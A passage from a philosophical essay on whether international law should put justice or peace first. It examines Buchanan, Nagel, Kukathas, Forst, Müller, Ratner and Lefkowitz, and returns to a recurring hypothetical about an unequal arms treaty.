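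### The argument in seven steps

In 2004 Buchanan, in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination*, published a theory of what the international legal system is for. The book's description sums up his position as the claim that the system should make justice, "not simply peace among states, a primary goal". Chapter 2, "The Commitment to Justice", defends that goal, and its case against aiming only at peace can be set out in seven steps:

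1. Justice is above all a matter of protecting everyone's basic human rights.
2. These include rights against being killed, injured or deprived of the means to live.
3. War violates these rights on a vast scale, and a war of aggression violates them by its nature.
4. An institution committed to justice must therefore try to prevent wars of aggression and to limit the harm that other wars do.
5. Peace between states can coexist with tyranny, which violates the same rights.
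6. An institution that aimed only at peace between states would therefore ignore many violations of the very rights that make peace worth having.
7. So the system should aim at justice, and in doing so it will pursue most of what people want from peace.

The fifth step is the easiest to defend. The Soviet government shot about 680,000 of its own people in 1937 and 1938, while it was not at war. Peace-first writers can answer part of this objection by opposing all armed conflict, including civil war. But the executions were not armed conflict, because the victims were unarmed prisoners.

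Buchanan treats peace as part of justice, whereas Galtung had defined peace to include justice. Either approach could settle the argument by definition alone. Buchanan's is less open to that objection because he argues that war is bad for what it does to the people in it, and that governments do the same things to people without a war. Anyone who rejects his conclusion has to explain what else makes war bad.

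One possible answer concerns soldiers who fight for the unjust side. Suppose a country kills 100,000 invaders while repelling an invasion. On many accounts of self-defence, the defenders violate nobody's rights, because soldiers who take part in an unjust attack lose their claim not to be attacked. Yet those deaths are a large part of what makes the war terrible. Buchanan could reply that the invading government violated its conscripts' rights by sending them to die. This seems right about conscripts but is harder to apply to volunteers, and someone who simply wants fewer people to die in wars does not need to distinguish between them.

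The first step depends on what counts as a basic human right, and Buchanan's account is undemanding. In the essays collected in *Human Rights, Legitimacy, and the Use of Force* (2010), he holds that human rights specify what is necessary to protect people's basic interests against standard threats, so that everyone has the opportunity for a minimally decent life. Institutions that list such rights should be able to consider new facts and a range of cultural perspectives, because philosophers working alone are likely to mistake local values for universal ones. The modesty of the account helps the argument because justice here means mainly protection against the worst things that happen to people, and preventing war is a large part of that. It would be a small part of justice if justice meant equal wealth for everyone.

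The conclusion covers only "most" of what people want from peace because justice permits some wars. A state may fight to defend itself, and on Buchanan's view outsiders may sometimes fight to stop a massacre. A writer committed to putting peace first would want to avoid some of these wars too, so the two views still disagree about some just wars.

Buchanan's phrase "a primary goal" allows international law to have other purposes, including peace as another primary goal, but it does not settle which should prevail when peace and justice conflict. It also does not commit him to any ranking of particular treaties. Sellers later defended the more sweeping view that peace and order without justice are "simple oppression" and that international law has no value unless it advances justice.

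### The natural duty of justice

Even if the seven steps succeed, they might show only that justice is a permissible goal, one that states may choose not to pursue. Buchanan argues that people are obligated to pursue it. His natural duty of justice is a limited duty to help ensure that everyone has access to just institutions, by which he mainly means institutions that protect basic human rights.

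A natural duty is one that people have without having promised or joined anything. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls described a natural duty to support just institutions and to help create them when doing so is not too burdensome. Buchanan makes this duty explicitly global. He begins from the equal worth of all persons. People's basic rights are not secure without institutions, since individuals acting out of kindness cannot stop a militia or run a court. Anyone who takes other people's worth seriously should therefore share the burden of providing such institutions, even for strangers with whom they have had no dealings.

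This conflicts with the common view that a state is an association for the mutual advantage of its members. Suppose a government sends troops to stop a massacre in a distant country that poses no threat to it, and 50 of its soldiers die. On that view, the government has misused its members' resources, much like a company director who gives away the shareholders' money. In *Human Rights, Legitimacy, and the Use of Force*, Buchanan argues that this view is incoherent and that a state is partly an instrument for promoting justice in the world. Such an intervention can then be permissible, and sometimes obligatory. For similar reasons, he rejects the idea that a state may base its foreign policy solely on the national interest.

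The size of the duty is hard to determine. Buchanan calls it "limited", which rules out the implausible demand that a country risk its own destruction for strangers, but the word does not specify how many soldiers or how much money a country owes. A duty that required only small donations would not be enough to build courts or peacekeeping forces.

The natural duty of justice also concerns protection rather than equal standing. A review of the 2010 collection criticizes the essays for lacking the egalitarian impulse of other cosmopolitan philosophers, though Buchanan later wrote about the fair spread of new technologies. If the treaty that the three armed states offer the dozen makes war less likely, the duty might even give the dozen a reason to accept it.

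### Legitimacy without state consent

In 1996 the International Court of Justice called sovereignty and consent "the very basis of international law", a view with wide support among international lawyers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *The Legitimacy of the International Legal System*, the seventh chapter of his book, Buchanan (2004) argues that the consent of states cannot make that system legitimate. If institutions exist to protect persons, their legitimacy depends on how they treat persons.

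In the same chapter, Buchanan argues that the system should become more democratic, but that majority voting among states is the wrong way to achieve this. Each state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, so the smallest two-thirds of the members could outvote the rest while representing less than a tenth of the world's population. Some of those members also do not hold free elections.

Buchanan proposed a minimum standard of justice in place of consent. According to Choe's *Just International Normative Structure*, the standard has two conditions. An institution must protect at least the most basic human rights of the people involved, and it must do so only through processes, policies and actions that respect those rights.

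Choe argues that the standard is too strict for the world as it is. Taken literally, it would immediately disqualify many existing institutions, states disagree about what the basic rights are, and the theory provides no way to enforce it. Buchanan and Keohane's 2006 account is more flexible. They ask whether an institution respects the least controversial human rights, whether it provides benefits that feasible alternatives would not, and whether it lives up to its own stated commitments. The institution should also be open and accountable enough for outsiders to check these things. The more of these tests it passes, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. Choe objects that counting the tests an institution passes gives no clear line between legitimate and illegitimate institutions.

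The lack of a clear line may be tolerable for judging an existing institution, because governments can keep supporting it while they press for improvements. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to ignore an institution on the ground that it is illegitimate, as some governments did with the Security Council in 1999.

### A coalition of democracies outside the United Nations

In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from attacking Albanians in Kosovo. The Security Council had not authorized the campaign, and Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution authorizing it. The bombing lasted 78 days. Yugoslav forces drove about 850,000 Albanians out of Kosovo, most of them after the bombing began. The forces then withdrew, which allowed the refugees to return. An independent commission concluded that the intervention was illegal but legitimate.

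Buchanan wanted to make such interventions less improvised. He proposed that liberal democracies form a coalition by treaty, with agreed rules for when its members could use force to stop grave violations of human rights. The coalition would act without the Security Council, so no veto could block it. It would be elitist at first, because governments that did not meet its standards could not join. Buchanan knew this would break existing law, but he argued that breaking the law can sometimes be justified as a way to improve the legal system, as long as those who do it consider how few resources the system has for reform.

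The coalition would also need protection against its own mistakes. In his essays on preventive war and on imposing democracy by force, Buchanan suggests a "multilateral accountability regime", which would examine an intervention afterwards and penalize the intervening states if it judged that they had acted wrongly. If a government invaded on the claim that its neighbour was preparing a genocide, and investigators found no such preparations, the regime would penalize it. Governments that expected this would have a reason to check their evidence before invading.

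Here Buchanan's theory recommends that a coalition act without Russia's or China's agreement, which a peace-first view would probably reject. Doing so would bypass the veto, a safeguard against war between great powers, in the very disputes where Russia or China objects. Other governments may also imitate the rule-breaking without meeting the high standards. In 2014 President Putin cited Kosovo to justify Russia's annexation of Crimea.

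Buchanan could reply that the alternative is not peace. The Khmer Rouge killed at least 1.5 million people in Cambodia between 1975 and 1979, and no international body stopped them. Vietnam stopped them by invading, and the General Assembly then called for foreign troops to leave and let the ousted regime keep Cambodia's seat. An international order that condemns the invasion more effectively than the killing is hard to defend to the people it failed. But Vietnam ended the slaughter for reasons of its own, and its example provides little evidence about how a standing coalition would behave. The strength of Buchanan's reply depends largely on whether the coalition would act mainly in cases like Cambodia or mainly where its members had interests at stake.

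### From "includes" to "takes priority"

If justice includes preventing war, as Buchanan argues, then a choice between peace and another part of justice is a choice within justice. The delegates still have to make that choice, and his argument doesn't tell them how. Similarly, a commitment to a person's health includes a commitment to their heart, but it doesn't tell a surgeon whether to risk the heart to save a leg.

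Suppose a dictator who has tortured thousands of people offers to step down if he receives immunity. If the new government refuses, he will fight, and 50,000 people will probably die in the civil war. His victims have a claim to see him tried, and the 50,000 have a right not to be killed. A writer who puts peace first would grant the immunity. Buchanan could reach the same answer by holding that a right to life is more basic than a claim to a trial, but then that ranking of rights would justify the immunity, rather than the fact that justice includes peace.

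The conflict is sharper when peace requires a government itself to violate a right. For example, a nuclear-armed state might demand the return of a dissident who has fled to a small neighbouring country. The state would torture and kill her if she were sent back. If the neighbour refused, there would be a 1 percent chance of a war that would kill 10 million people, or 100,000 expected deaths.

If the aim is to minimize rights violations, the small country should hand her over. If her rights are side constraints in Nozick's sense, the country must not hand her over, and Buchanan's second condition for legitimacy supports the same conclusion. The act that best protects peace would then be unjust, even though protecting peace is part of justice.

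Nagel explains why many people accept constraints of this kind. He holds that nobody may kill an innocent person, even to save their own life. In his view, everyone has a great interest in being a person whom others may not treat in certain ways, and this outweighs the small risk of dying because one has to respect the rule. But he was comparing common rules with rare dangers, and the comparison changes when keeping the rule once could lead to millions of deaths. Nozick left open whether a constraint would still hold if breaking it were the only way to avoid a moral catastrophe. Risse (2011), in *Global Justice*, takes a similar middle position, holding that the demands of justice are the hardest to outweigh but that Kant went too far in thinking life would not be worth living without justice.

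The result is different when peace conflicts with equality instead of basic rights, as it does in the treaty of the three states. Buchanan bases the argument for including peace in justice on basic human rights, without dismissing distributive justice. If those rights come first within justice, preventing a catastrophic war comes before equal terms between states. A follower of Buchanan and a follower of the peace-first view could therefore vote the same way on the treaty, provided war is likely without it and the inequality is needed to prevent that war.

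Buchanan's argument supports the claim that people should care about peace largely because of what war does to them. It gives weaker support to a rule about whether peace or justice comes first. Still, under his argument, a government can no longer defend every concession to a tyrant by saying that peace comes before justice. It has to say whose rights the concession protects, whose it gives up, and how likely war is without the concession.

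### Kukathas: the danger of power created for justice

In *The Mirage of Global Justice*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2006) argues that pursuing global justice is a mistake. It is dangerous, in his view, because it requires powerful international agencies or gives strong states and coalitions an excuse to use their power more often. He thinks that nobody can design institutions that separate power created to do good from power created to do evil, and that the first concern in designing any institution should therefore be to limit power.

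Buchanan's coalition is easy to criticize because its members would include most of the world's strongest armies, decide who could join, and act where the rest of the world had refused permission. In 2003 two liberal democracies, the United States and Britain, invaded Iraq on the basis of false claims about its weapons and partly justified the war by the nature of Saddam Hussein's rule. But France and Germany opposed the war, so a coalition that needed their agreement might have refused to authorize it.

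Kukathas's position supports the peace-first view less than it may seem to. Hobbes wanted a sovereign to secure peace, and Kelsen, also for peace, wanted a court and eventually a police force. An agency strong enough to stop states from building forbidden weapons could also abuse its strength. If the danger of concentrated power counts against pursuing justice through institutions, it also counts against pursuing peace through them, except by means such as arms reductions that leave everyone weaker.

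The best basis for an answer is Buchanan's accountability regime. He accepts that states that use force will make errors and abuse their position, and he proposes to reduce both through review and penalties. Domestic constitutions offer some evidence that this can work. Courts and elections do not reliably keep power in good hands, but they discourage some abuses, and few people conclude that a country would be safer without a government. The comparison holds least well for the most powerful states. A court can order a minister to obey because other officials will enforce the order, but a panel that ruled against the United States would depend on much weaker states to enforce its ruling.

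A second answer is that refusing to create international power leaves existing power in place. A dictator's victims already live under a power that nobody limits. Langlois argues in *Is global justice a mirage?* that Kukathas is wrong to dismiss efforts to achieve global justice, since he shares their proponents' concern about inequality and other injustices and supports international law. Justice itself requires some limits on power. A treaty that forbids torture, for example, takes a power away from every government that signs it, without requiring an army.

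Kukathas's warning therefore applies strongly to a coalition with the right to invade, but only weakly to rules that mainly restrict what governments may do. Inspectorates and sanctions committees fall between the two, and how strongly the warning applies to them probably depends on who can dismiss their officials and overturn their decisions.

### Nagel: no full justice without a sovereign

Nagel objects that the full demands of justice do not apply between countries. He draws on Hobbes but does not rely on Hobbes's view that people are moved by self-interest. Even people who sincerely want to live on just terms with others, he argues, can do so only through stable laws and institutions that most people follow. They need assurance that others will comply, and in a large population only a government that can enforce its rules can provide it.

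Two views are compatible with this. Cosmopolitans hold that everyone owes everyone else fair treatment, so the lack of a world government is an unfortunate obstacle to justice. On what Nagel calls the political conception, states create the duty of fair treatment rather than just putting an existing duty into effect. He finds the choice difficult but thinks the political conception is probably correct.

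His reason is that a state both forces its citizens to obey its laws and acts in their name, so each citizen is subject to the system and, in a sense, one of its authors. Citizens are therefore responsible for the inequalities the system produces and may ask why they should accept them. An immigration law can change the life of a foreigner it keeps out, but the state does not impose that law in the foreigner's name or ask for their support. The state owes foreigners respect for their human rights, and rescue or asylum in emergencies, but not equal consideration of their interests.

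Nagel applies this to the world economy. He cites figures from around 2000 showing that about a fifth of humanity lived on less than a dollar a day, while the 15 percent in rich economies had an average income of about 75 dollars a day. He thinks rich countries have a humanitarian duty to relieve extreme poverty, whatever justice requires. But in his view, the trade that connects an American with a Brazilian coffee grower or a Filipino who assembles computers rests on bargains between governments, and does not make these people fellow members of a system that must treat them as equals.

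Most of Buchanan's argument survives this, because its first step concerns basic human rights. Nagel says that rights against violence, slavery and coercion hold everywhere and do not depend on shared institutions. He also accepts a secondary duty to protect people abroad from the worst violations, and notes that such protection is practically impossible on a world scale without institutions for verification and enforcement. His position is close to a natural duty of justice with a narrower scope. The difference, as Nagel describes it, is that everyone may have a right to live in a just society, but nobody has a duty to live in a just society with everyone.

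Nagel's claim is a stronger objection to Buchanan's complaint that Rawls left out international distributive justice, because if Nagel is right, Rawls had good reason to leave it out. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, give the best available reply. They distinguish a strong version of Nagel's view, in which only humanitarian duties apply without a state, from a weaker one, in which only the full egalitarian demands require a state. Bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Labour Organization make rules with large effects on people's lives, and a country can hardly stay out of the world trading system. Cohen and Sabel argue that such bodies owe the people affected more than humanitarian aid, even if they do not owe them equal shares. For instance, they should take some account of those people's interests when making the rules.

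Nagel had considered a sliding scale of this sort and found it less plausible than either of the two simpler views. He argued that an institution that acts for governments, and reaches individuals only through them, has not asked individuals for the kind of support that creates duties of justice. But it is not obvious why being made an author of a rule should matter so much more than being subject to it. A farmer who loses her livelihood because of a trade rule may have a stronger complaint if nobody claimed to act in her name. The sliding scale also fits practice fairly well. In the ozone negotiations, governments accepted that rich countries should pay poorer countries' extra costs, though neither side thought they were founding a common state.

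Nagel recognizes that his view gives rich countries a reason to keep international institutions weak. They want effective action on problems such as climate change, but a body strong enough to provide it would face demands for democracy and fair shares. He does not expect a sense of justice to overcome this reluctance. He argues that historically, concentrated power usually came before demands for legitimacy. The thirteen American states could form a union only by protecting slavery, and Lincoln preserved that union by force because he saw it as the condition for any later progress. Nagel therefore speculates that the most likely route to global justice is to create plainly unjust global institutions that today's most powerful states can tolerate and that others can then fight to change.

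This is nearly the opposite of Kukathas's advice, since it recommends creating the kind of power he most fears. It also gives the dozen states a reason to accept the unequal treaty, because an inspectorate serving three privileged states might one day inspect all fifteen. Even someone who puts justice first could endorse that reason. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent, however. American reformers could eventually use votes, courts and an army against slavery, but the treaty's non-nuclear members have had nothing comparable to use against the five nuclear powers.

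## 2013 to 2017: whether peace is part of justice or its rival

Buchanan counted the prevention of war among the things justice requires. But people disagree about what justice requires and sometimes fight over it, so pursuing justice can also cause wars. In November 2010, two German scholars gave contrasting papers on this problem at a conference in Frankfurt. The programme from the research network Normative Orders lists them on the same panel, and their papers became neighbouring chapters of the 2013 volume *Justice and Peace*.

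### Müller: justice as a cause of conflict

Harald Müller, a political scientist at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, called his paper "Good Things Do Not Always Go Together". The social theorist Jon Elster (2010) had said in *Justice, Truth, Peace* that people tend to assume good things do go together, partly from wishful thinking and partly because they dislike trade-offs. Müller's example was the promotion of democracy, which Western governments regard as a matter of justice. According to Hellmann's *Justice and/or Peace?*, Müller found that it had brought moderate peace to Bosnia, doubtful results to Congo and disaster to Afghanistan.

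In a later essay in *Justice from an Interdisciplinary Perspective*, Müller (2019) explains how a shared wish for justice can divide people. Psychologists asked Australians, New Zealanders and Americans how to compare countries' performance at the Olympic Games. Americans wanted to count medals and could not see why anyone would do otherwise. Australians, and especially New Zealanders, thought it fairer to adjust for population or the size of the economy. All three groups wanted a just standard, but each chose the one that favoured its own team. Müller thinks this bias is largely unconscious. That makes compromise harder, because people who believe they are defending what is rightfully theirs tend to see it as a loss.

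People will also give up money to avoid being treated unfairly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide ten coins, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested second player would accept a single coin. In experiments, second players usually refuse offers below about a third of the total, and first players mostly offer 40 to 50 percent. If governments behave like this, the dozen states might reject the unequal treaty even though it would make them safer. But players risk only a few coins, and a cabinet facing a possible war may accept unfair terms that a player would refuse.

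Calling something a matter of justice, which Müller terms "justization", can make a dispute worse. *Justice in international diplomacy*, from Müller's institute, HSFK, explains that the label leads other governments to expect stubbornness and rallies the public at home. Leaders who later compromise have to explain themselves to the people they mobilized. President Sadat of Egypt and Prime Minister Rabin of Israel were murdered after making peace agreements that some of their citizens considered a betrayal.

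Müller's main historical evidence comes from the political scientist David Welch, who studied the major conflicts between great powers since 1815 and found that claims of justice strongly influenced most of them. It is hard to know how much these claims caused the wars and how much they justified them. Müller himself points out that people who harm others commonly describe the harm as punishment, protection or self-defence.

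In a 2010 working paper, an earlier version of his chapter for Diawara and colleagues, Müller did, however, write that a just peace is probably the most stable kind, provided all the parties see it as just. Fehl, Peters and colleagues, in a 2019 volume from his institute, likewise found that arrangements people regard as just support peace, but that the pursuit of justice can start or prolong conflicts. On this account, agreement about justice keeps the peace, and a treaty that is just by the best philosophical theory might fail to do so if the parties do not see it as just.

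Müller doubts that philosophers can supply the agreement. Each of them theorizes from within a particular culture, and even the most honest cannot be sure of having escaped its bias. He therefore proposes that researchers study justice as a kind of claim, recording what each party says it is entitled to without first deciding who is right. Shared standards can then come only from negotiation among as many parties as possible, which he describes as "busy, boring, controversial and inglorious" work. Negotiators can start where their ideas of justice already overlap, or they can solve a practical problem first and then work out what principle the solution rests on. The ozone fund could be an example of the second method, since governments that had agreed to pay for converting refrigerator factories could draw from that agreement a principle about who should pay to protect the atmosphere.

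Kelsen also thought reason could not settle disputes about justice, but he wanted a court to decide disputes between states. Müller relies on diplomats, whose advantage is that they can change an unfair rule that a judge would have to apply.

Müller's scepticism goes further than his evidence, though. Some conceptions of justice can be much more biased than others, as the Nazi doctrine of *Lebensraum* was, even if nobody can be sure of being unbiased. Negotiators also have unequal power. If the dozen states sign the treaty because they are afraid, it is hard to see how he could distinguish their signatures from real agreement about what is just.

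### Forst: the right to a justification

Rainer Forst, a philosopher at Goethe University Frankfurt, tries to draw that distinction. He starts from the fact that people in every culture, when they object to a rule, ask why they should have to live under it. He holds that everyone has a basic right to an answer.

According to a review of Forst's work in Ethics & International Affairs (2012), a justification must be reciprocal and general. Reciprocity means that nobody may claim a privilege while denying it to others in the same position. Generality means that everyone affected could accept the reasons. Human rights protect what nobody could justify denying to others on these terms. In Forst's view, the first task of justice is to free institutions from "arbitrary rule or domination".

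He therefore sees justice as mainly about how people stand towards one another. In a lecture summarized in the Munk School's *Two Pictures of Justice*, he contrasts this with a picture that focuses on the goods each person receives. Suppose the three states gave the dozen free electricity and medicines made with the forbidden technology. That might satisfy someone who judges a treaty by who gets what. Forst could still object that the dozen would live under a rule they had no power to question.

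This gives Forst an answer to Müller's point about culture. People who reject a foreign standard of justice because outsiders impose it are already claiming that nobody may rule them without good reason, so they are exercising the right to justification. This answer works well against people who object to all imposition, but less well against a dictator who demands reasons from foreign governments while thinking he owes none to his subjects. Forst can say that the dictator violates reciprocity, but the dictator never accepted reciprocity as a requirement.

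A critic in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a similar objection. Forst calls the duty to justify oneself an "insight" that moral persons have, which the critic says assumes the duty exists instead of showing that it does. The objection seems fair, but the peace-first view also needs a starting point that it cannot prove, as Kelsen recognized when he presented his pacifism as a preference.

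Forst ranks justice above peace because a peace that rests on domination cannot be justified to the people who live under it. He also thinks justice demands peace, at least at its core. He has in mind "peace by law", with Kant's requirement of publicity made democratic. The three states would have to announce their terms openly, and the people affected would also have to take part in deciding whether those terms are justified. Forst's view does not license wars for democracy, and he warns that those who set out to spread a just order can become oppressors.

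Forst's later essay *Might and Right* (2021), on the philosopher Arthur Ripstein's reading of Kant, describes what he calls a paradox of peace. Peace is supposed to end the practice of might making right, yet making peace often seems to require people to accept that might did make right in the past. Vattel's rule on conquest and the cut-off date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty are examples. Forst thinks Ripstein affirms this requirement, and he wants philosophers to question it. But few borders would be safe if every past conquest were open to challenge.

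The dozen could put justice first, in Forst's sense, and still sign the treaty. Their citizens might accept "You will all be safer" as a reason if the danger is real and no treaty with more equal terms would reduce it as much. The three would have to argue both points to those citizens and explain why they should be the ones to keep the technology.

In practice, Müller and Forst are closer than their rankings suggest, since both look to a process for the answer. So does Kadelbach, who concludes in the same book by Diawara and colleagues that only a procedural model may be able to balance peace and justice in international law. Müller and Forst disagree about what the process must be like for its result to count. Forst better explains why signing a treaty out of fear does not make it just. But Müller's work on diplomacy gives reason for caution about using that explanation in negotiations,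 because a government may leave if its exemption is described as domination.

### Ratner's three-step test

Steven Ratner, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thought that philosophers and international lawyers were ignoring each other. In his view, philosophers wrote about global justice as if existing law had no moral worth, and lawyers made moral choices without admitting it. In his book *The Thin Justice of International Law* (2015), he judged the main rules of international law by a standard of justice with two "pillars", peace and basic human rights. Like Buchanan, Ratner treats peace as part of justice, but he lists it separately from rights.

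By peace he means negative peace, within states as well as between them, and he counts as basic only those human rights that states generally accept. The word "thin" comes from the political theorist Michael Walzer, who used it for a moral minimum shared across cultures. In a summary of the book, Ratner (2015), in *Introducing The Thin Justice of International Law*, sets out a test with three steps:

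1. If a rule advances peace, presume that it is just, and then check whether it interferes with basic human rights. If it doesn't, it passes.
2. If it does interfere with them, the rule is unjust. Look for an alternative that respects those rights while disrupting peace as little as possible.
3. If a rule undermines peace, presume that it is unjust. It can be defended only if respect for human rights requires it, and even then it must disrupt peace as little as possible.

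Peace comes first in the test but does not have lexical priority over rights. A rule that interferes with basic rights is unjust however much it helps to prevent war, and a rule that harms peace can still pass if people's rights depend on it.

Secession is an example of how the steps work together. Suppose lawyers are comparing three rules on whether a region may leave its state without the state's agreement. The first forbids it, the second allows it only where the state grossly abuses the basic rights of the people there, and the third allows it whenever a majority in the region votes to leave.

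The total ban probably advances peace, because attempts to secede often lead to war, so it passes the first part of step 1. But it fails because it interferes with basic rights by leaving a persecuted minority with no lawful way out. Step 2 then requires an alternative, and an exception for gross abuse protects the minority with fairly little harm to peace. The majority-vote rule goes to step 3, because Ratner expects it to encourage more regions to break away and more governments to fight them. Basic rights do not require it, since the narrower exception already covers people who suffer gross abuse. Ratner therefore endorses the ban with the exception for gross abuse. He rejects more permissive proposals from philosophers such as David Copp, Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman.

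Ratner finds that the Security Council veto serves peace and helps to hold the international legal system together. But an unrestricted veto has stopped the Council from responding to atrocities, so it fails the test for human rights. Step 2 therefore points towards a narrower veto. For example, France and Mexico proposed in 2015 that the five permanent members promise not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Ratner also accepts that some states should have a permanent role on the Council, but not that they should always be the present five.

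In a review of *The Thin Justice of International Law*, Carmen Pavel says the Council is unproblematic by Ratner's two pillars. That overlooks Ratner's objection to the unrestricted veto, but she is right that the pillars leave out a good deal. She would also require an institution to follow fair procedures, provide benefits that people could not get otherwise, achieve its own goals, and be open to challenge and revision. These requirements resemble Buchanan and Keohane's tests for legitimacy. Pavel thinks the Council fails all four and that almost any majority or supermajority voting would do better. This seems too confident, since the great powers made clear at San Francisco that there would be no Charter without the veto.

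The unequal treaty of the three states passes Ratner's test easily, because it reduces the danger of war and might violate nobody's basic rights. Its unequal distribution of the technology does not count against it, and Ratner treats the fairness of a procedure as distinct from its justice. In *Thick Law, Thin Justice*, Patrick Macklem (2017) thinks these limits are hard to defend, since Ratner puts peace first because human welfare and flourishing depend on it. Macklem argues that this makes welfare the more basic value, so the standard should include either a third pillar that promotes welfare directly or a longer list of rights, including a right to development. Ratner had considered a pillar for economic welfare but dropped it because he sensed that the other two mattered more. Macklem also objects that Ratner takes the division of the world into sovereign states for granted and never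 asks whether it and its economic effects are just.

Ratner can say that thin justice is only a minimum. He ends the book with a thicker standard, under which a rule should advance human rights without interfering with peace. This makes rights the goal and peace the limit, reversing their roles in the thin standard. He would apply the thicker standard only after reforming the rules that fail the thin one, and he warns against reforms that would endanger existing peace.

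The limit that rights place on peace is also weaker than it first appears. Ratner normally counts a rule as interfering with basic rights only if it reduces overall respect for them, so a rule that led to some people's torture could pass if it prevented more torture elsewhere. Ratner mentions a stricter reading, which treats rights as side constraints and would rule this out, and leaves readers free to adopt it.

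Ratner's usual reading of the test makes it depend heavily on predictions, as the international lawyer Dapo Akande pointed out in a comment on EJIL: Talk!'s *Introducing The Thin Justice of International Law*. Ratner considers it unjust to ban all humanitarian interventions that lack the Security Council's approval. Akande asked how he could know this without knowing whether such interventions protect more rights than they violate. Ratner conceded that a complete ban would be just if interventions did more harm than good overall, and he welcomed an empirical debate on the point. He thinks the law should tolerate such interventions in very limited circumstances. He added that people who dislike judging rules by predictions should not be consequentialists, who judge rules by their results.

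### Lefkowitz: shorthand or a separate value

In *Reflections on The Thin Justice of International Law* (2015), published by Ethics & International Affairs, the philosopher David Lefkowitz asked why Ratner needs two pillars if both depend on how many people a rule will harm. He agreed with many of Ratner's conclusions but argued that peace should not be part of a theory of justice. In his view, an appeal to peace is either shorthand for a prediction that fewer people will have their rights violated, or an appeal to a value other than justice.

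An example with invented numbers shows how the shorthand works. Rule A forbids secession even to some groups with a moral right to it, which wrongs 100,000 people. It also carries a 1 percent risk of a war that would violate the rights of 10 million. Rule B lets those groups secede and wrongs nobody, but carries a higher risk of the same war.

| Rule | People wronged by the rule itself | Risk of war | Expected violations from war | Total |
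|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 1% | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| B, if the risk is 5% | 0 | 5% | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| B, if the risk is 1.5% | 0 | 1.5% | 150,000 | 150,000 |

If Rule B carries a 5 percent risk of war, Rule A is better because it leads to fewer expected violations of rights. The calculation counts nothing else, so a person who cared only about rights would also choose Rule A. The choice therefore doesn't show that peace has outweighed justice. At a risk of 1.5 percent, the same person would choose Rule B. The two rules lead to the same number of expected violations when B's risk of war is one percentage point higher than A's, because one percent of 10 million is 100,000.

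Buchanan could accept all of this, since he values peace largely because war violates rights. The argument is more of a problem for Ratner, who lists peace as a separate pillar. Ratner had anticipated it and answered that peace also contributes to human flourishing and to the welfare of animals and the planet. Lefkowitz replies that these other benefits don't seem to affect how Ratner assesses particular rules.

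They could affect the choice of rule, however. Suppose the same war would also bring suffering to another 20 million people without violating their rights, such as volunteers in the aggressor's army and the families who mourn them. Under Rule B, with its 1.5 percent risk of war, the expected number of people harmed is now 450,000 (1.5 percent of 30 million). Under Rule A it is 400,000, which is the 100,000 people the rule wrongs plus 1 percent of 30 million. Someone who wants to reduce suffering of every kind would therefore choose Rule A, even though Rule B leads to fewer rights violations.

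In this version, peace is a separate value from justice. Lefkowitz thinks many people who call for peace in long conflicts have something like this in mind, because they want fewer deaths and want to set aside who owes what to whom. He does not object to this, but he denies that it is justice, which concerns what people are due. Ratner suggests at one point that people might *deserve* to live free of armed conflict, which would make peace part of justice. Lefkowitz finds the brief argument for this unconvincing and doubts that it would support a claim to peace beyond what people's rights already give them.

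As Lefkowitz admits, the choice between these descriptions rarely changes which rule to adopt, but it does change what one should tell the 100,000 people. If peace is part of justice, a government can tell them that Rule A is just because it is the best anyone can do. Lefkowitz thinks this is false, and that they should be told the rule treats them unjustly because other people would respond unjustly if they used their right to secede.

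He takes the demand for honesty from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who discussed the case of a German woman who reported her husband to the authorities in 1944 for insulting Hitler because she wanted to be rid of him. A court sentenced the husband to death, but he was sent to the front instead. Hart thought that if a later government wanted to punish her, it should pass an openly retroactive law and admit that it was sacrificing one principle for another.

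Müller's findings suggest a drawback to such candour. If a treaty contains an admission that it has wronged 100,000 people, it gives them a powerful grievance, which their leaders may use to start the war the treaty was meant to prevent. But the admission would also help to keep the injustice from becoming permanent. In 2026 the five recognized nuclear states deleted the reminder that their privilege was temporary. That would have been harder if the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had described the privilege as an injustice tolerated only for the sake of peace.

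Lefkowitz also doubts Ratner's predictions about secession. Allowing secession only after gross abuse gives separatists a reason to provoke their government into committing atrocities, and there is some evidence that the Kosovo Liberation Army did so to draw NATO into its war with Serbia. A total ban, or deliberate vagueness in the law, might therefore protect people better than Ratner's exception. A list of violent secessions also does not prove that a more permissive rule would cause more of them. Proving that would require knowing how governments and separatists would have behaved under a different rule, which is very hard to find out.

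In the example, a difference of one percentage point in the risk of war decides which rule is better, and nobody can estimate such risks that precisely. Lefkowitz suggests that Ratner may do best to adopt maximin, the precautionary principle of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks maximin is reasonable only when people have little confidence in their probability estimates, they care little about gains above a certain minimum, and falling below that minimum would be catastrophic.

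Even then, maximin supports Ratner's position only if the stricter rule secures the minimum. In the example, war is possible under both rules. The worst outcome under Rule A is a war plus 100,000 people wronged by the rule, while under Rule B it is only the war. Taken literally, maximin therefore favours Rule B, the more permissive one. To defend Rule A, Ratner would have to argue that it makes war less likely, but maximin was supposed to make such predictions unnecessary.

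### The 2017 panel

Practising lawyers heard the question debated in April 2017, when the American Society of International Law held a panel on the value and purpose of international law at its annual meeting. Mortimer Sellers argued for justice, Cecilia Bailliet for peace, and Maxwell Chibundu against choosing a single purpose.

Sellers used "justice" to mean a world order for the common good in which everyone counts and nobody is dominated. He quoted the Roman historian Tacitus, who has a British chieftain say that the Romans make a wasteland and call it peace. Sellers also thought that justice explains why international law works. Since there is little enforcement, he argued, states obey the law because they want to be just or to seem just. He treated state consent only as useful evidence of what justice requires.

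The claim about obedience is too sweeping. Argentina has good reason to forgo nuclear weapons as long as Brazil does, whether or not either country cares about looking just. Tacitus's line is a good answer to anyone who calls conquest peace, but it does not settle what to do about an unfair treaty that prevents devastation.

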